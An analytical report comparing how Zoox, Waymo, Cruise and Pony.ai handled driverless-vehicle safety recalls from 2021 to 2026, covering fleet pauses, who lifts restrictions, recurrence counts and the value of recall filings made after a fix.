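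On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas. At more than 40 mph, Zoox's software could be too confident that a vehicle creeping out of a driveway would keep going, and plan its own path accordingly. If the other vehicle stopped instead, the robotaxi could not react in time. The company reacted in stages, as Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes:

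1. It stopped all its driverless cars on the day of the crash.
2. Two days later, after simulations indicated that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, it reopened its slower areas and kept the cars off faster routes in Las Vegas.
3. It confirmed the root cause on April 11, tested new software, and reopened everywhere by April 17.

Three weeks later, Zoox stopped its driverless fleet again. In San Francisco, an e-scooter rider ran into a stationary robotaxi and fell beside it, and the car then started to move. It didn't touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the initial collision. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a very slow or stopped car could lose track of a person lying next to it. The danger was much like the one in the Cruise crash of 2023, but Zoox told NHTSA about the incident the next day and kept its driverless cars off the road for 13 days.

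Zoox responded differently that fall. Between late August and early December, it found 62 cases in which a car crossed a lane line unnecessarily near an intersection, about four a week. Some cars stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) gives several causes, including double-parked vehicles that the software mislabeled, and mentions no pause.

Zoox paused all operations after one incident in April and again after one in May, but it apparently kept driving through 62 lane crossings in the fall. No car hit anything in those crossings, and a pause would have had to last until Zoox fixed several causes. Stopping may also have been easier in the spring, when Zoox's filings still described its driverless cars as test vehicles.

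In June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. A remote operator guided it out. There was no collision, so the federal crash reporting order would not have required a report. Zoox reported the incident to NHTSA five days later because the federal exemption program required it to report such events, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The company first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires and then updated the software.

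### Acting before the cause is clear

The company made the first change in 16 of the 17 cases, though a regulator was often already involved. NHTSA had begun investigating the braking of Cruise's and Zoox's cars, and Waymo's school bus violations, before the companies sent out their updates. In the remaining case, the Cruise crash of October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits two days before the company stopped its fleet.

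Zoox in the spring of 2025 and Waymo in 2026 imposed restrictions before they had established the cause, when it is difficult to know how wide a restriction needs to be. Zoox began with a complete stop and reopened as it learned more. Waymo began with a narrow flood restriction, which proved too narrow a month later during a storm in Atlanta.

Zoox's approach is safer, but it was also much easier for Zoox because its fleet was small. A complete stop at Waymo would cancel more than half a million rides a week. Waymo could still have used part of the approach by stopping service in flood-prone cities first and resuming it one city at a time.

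### Who decides to reopen

| Restriction | Who decides when to lift it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox, driverless fleet, April 2025 | Zoox | 9 days, with a partial reopening after 2 |
| Zoox, driverless fleet, May 2025 | Zoox | 13 days |
| Waymo, San Antonio, April 2026 | Waymo | At least 31 days |
| Waymo, freeways, May 2026 | Waymo | 37 days |
| Pony.ai, driverless testing, 2021 | California DMV | About a year, and then only with a safety driver |
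| Cruise, driverless service and testing, October 2023 | California DMV | Never lifted |
| Waymo, California freeways, November 2026 | California DMV | Still in force |

The restrictions that companies lifted themselves all ended within about six weeks, while the DMV's have lasted much longer. The DMV mostly stepped in when it considered the danger more serious or had lost trust in the company, so the difference doesn't prove that the companies reopened too early.

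The evidence differs, though. Zoox relied on simulation, test drives and its own "safety clearance process", and its recall reports include neither the results nor the standard the cars had to meet. Waymo's report on its June freeway recall also omits both. When the DMV decides, the company at least has to convince someone outside it, although the state's rules don't set a standard for passing either.

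Evidence about a corrected fault is also of little use in judging other faults. Zoox's software for creeping vehicles may have worked perfectly, but 21 days after the cars returned, one of them started moving beside a person on the ground.

### Harm and public attention

At least 11 of the 17 recalls followed incidents with no known injuries. The worst incident, in which a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian, led to the most severe restriction. Among the less serious incidents, the harm done was a poor predictor of the response.

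Waymo's cars hit gates and chains 16 times without hitting anyone, and the company never reported restricting where they could drive. The cars also hit nobody when they passed school buses, but NHTSA and the NTSB both investigated, and Austin's school district asked for limits on when the cars could operate. The difference is partly justified because hitting a child crossing the road would do far more harm than hitting a gate. Cameras on Austin's buses also made the violations hard to overlook.

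Even a serious crash may not lead to a recall. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and both federal agencies opened investigations, Claims Journal reported. None of the recalls in the table concerns that crash. A crash can have causes other than a defect in the car, and investigators may take a year or more to decide.

The location of an incident also matters. Pony.ai's car hit a street sign in California and Waymo's hit a utility pole in Arizona, both without injuring anyone. Pony.ai lost its driverless permit, while Waymo kept operating. Pony.ai's failure was arguably worse, because the whole driving system shut down while the car was moving, but California also had a permit it could take away.

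### How much the counts can show

Any comparison of how often problems came back after each kind of remedy is tentative. We know something about the outcome in 14 cases, seven with a restriction and seven without. The problem recurred in three of the cases with a restriction and in one of those without, or two if we count Zoox's lane crossings.

The three-to-one split is not evidence that restrictions work worse. If the kind of remedy made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance 56% of the time. Companies also tend to impose restrictions when they have no software ready, so they use restrictions for the harder problems. The two freeway recalls addressed the same problem, which came back after the first, so the table counts it twice.

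Differences in exposure probably matter even more. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week, while Zoox drove about 1.2 million test miles in California in a year. A fault that appears once in two million miles would show up about once a week at Waymo and once every 20 months at Zoox's California pace. Pony.ai had three affected cars. For these smaller fleets, the lack of a known recurrence may only mean that the cars have not met the same situation again.

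The table also includes only problems that ended in a recall. It omits Cruise's August 2023 agreement to halve its fleet and the 1,593 times Waymo's cars stalled during San Francisco's power outage. No one is required to publish a list of all restrictions, which would look different from this table.

Seventeen cases are too few to estimate how often to expect these outcomes, but even one case can show that an outcome is possible. The problem returned after a software remedy in Waymo's school bus and freeway cases, and after a restriction in its flood case. Zoox stopped its whole driverless fleet on the day of a crash.

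### Are recalls after the fix just paperwork?

At least 12 of the 17 recalls came after the company had finished installing the new software. Pony.ai, Waymo (for the gates) and Zoox (for hard braking) each filed more than four months after the last car got its update. People understandably regard such recalls as a formality. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan wrote that "the taxis aren't going anywhere" to describe the practical effect of Waymo's November 2026 recall.

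The legal duties also look weaker when a company owns all its cars. In a letter about Zoox's first recall, NHTSA reminded the company that it could not sell a defective system before fixing it and would have to file eight quarterly progress reports. Zoox had already fixed every affected driverless car and had never offered them for sale. The progress reports begin after a company notifies its purchasers, and Zoox had no purchasers. California's DMV can suspend vehicles under an open recall, but the recall may no longer be open if the company has completed the remedy by the time it files.

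NHTSA attaches more importance to these filings. When Pony.ai made the first one, Steven Cliff, the agency's deputy administrator, said that road users needed the same protection whether a human or a computer was driving. *Pony.ai Recalls Three Vehicles With Autonomous Driving software* (Hope, 2022) quotes him as promising that NHTSA would make sure developers "prioritize safety".

The better argument for late recalls is that they create a public record that others can check. Without them, we would know much less about how Zoox restricted its cars by speed or how Waymo's committees decide to restrict the fleet. A recall also commits a company to a remedy and a date. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, when NHTSA opened its query into Waymo's school bus recall in November 2026, it could compare incidents before and after November 17, 2025, the date Waymo gave for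 completing the update. Without the filing, investigators would first have had to establish what Waymo had changed and when.

The quality of that record varies. Pony.ai explained its failure in detail, including the rounding error. Waymo left the cause field blank in all six recalls it filed from February 2024 to June 2026, although its defect descriptions sometimes reveal part of the cause. An engineer at another company could learn a lot from Pony.ai's report, but less from Waymo's report on floods.

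Companies also don't seem to produce the record entirely voluntarily. In at least six of the 12 late filings, NHTSA had already opened an investigation, suggested a recall or asked about one. Waymo discussed the towed pickup with the agency on five days, and its Safety Board decided on the recall on the last of them. This suggests that recalls are more than paperwork, since otherwise NHTSA would have had little reason to keep asking and the companies would have had little reason to wait.

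The stronger complaint is that a company can fix a fault first and decide later that it was a defect, because the deadline of five working days runs only from that decision. Waymo finished its update for gates on December 26, 2024, and its Safety Board decided on a recall on May 1, 2025. During those four months, other developers could not use Waymo's account of the defect to check their own cars.
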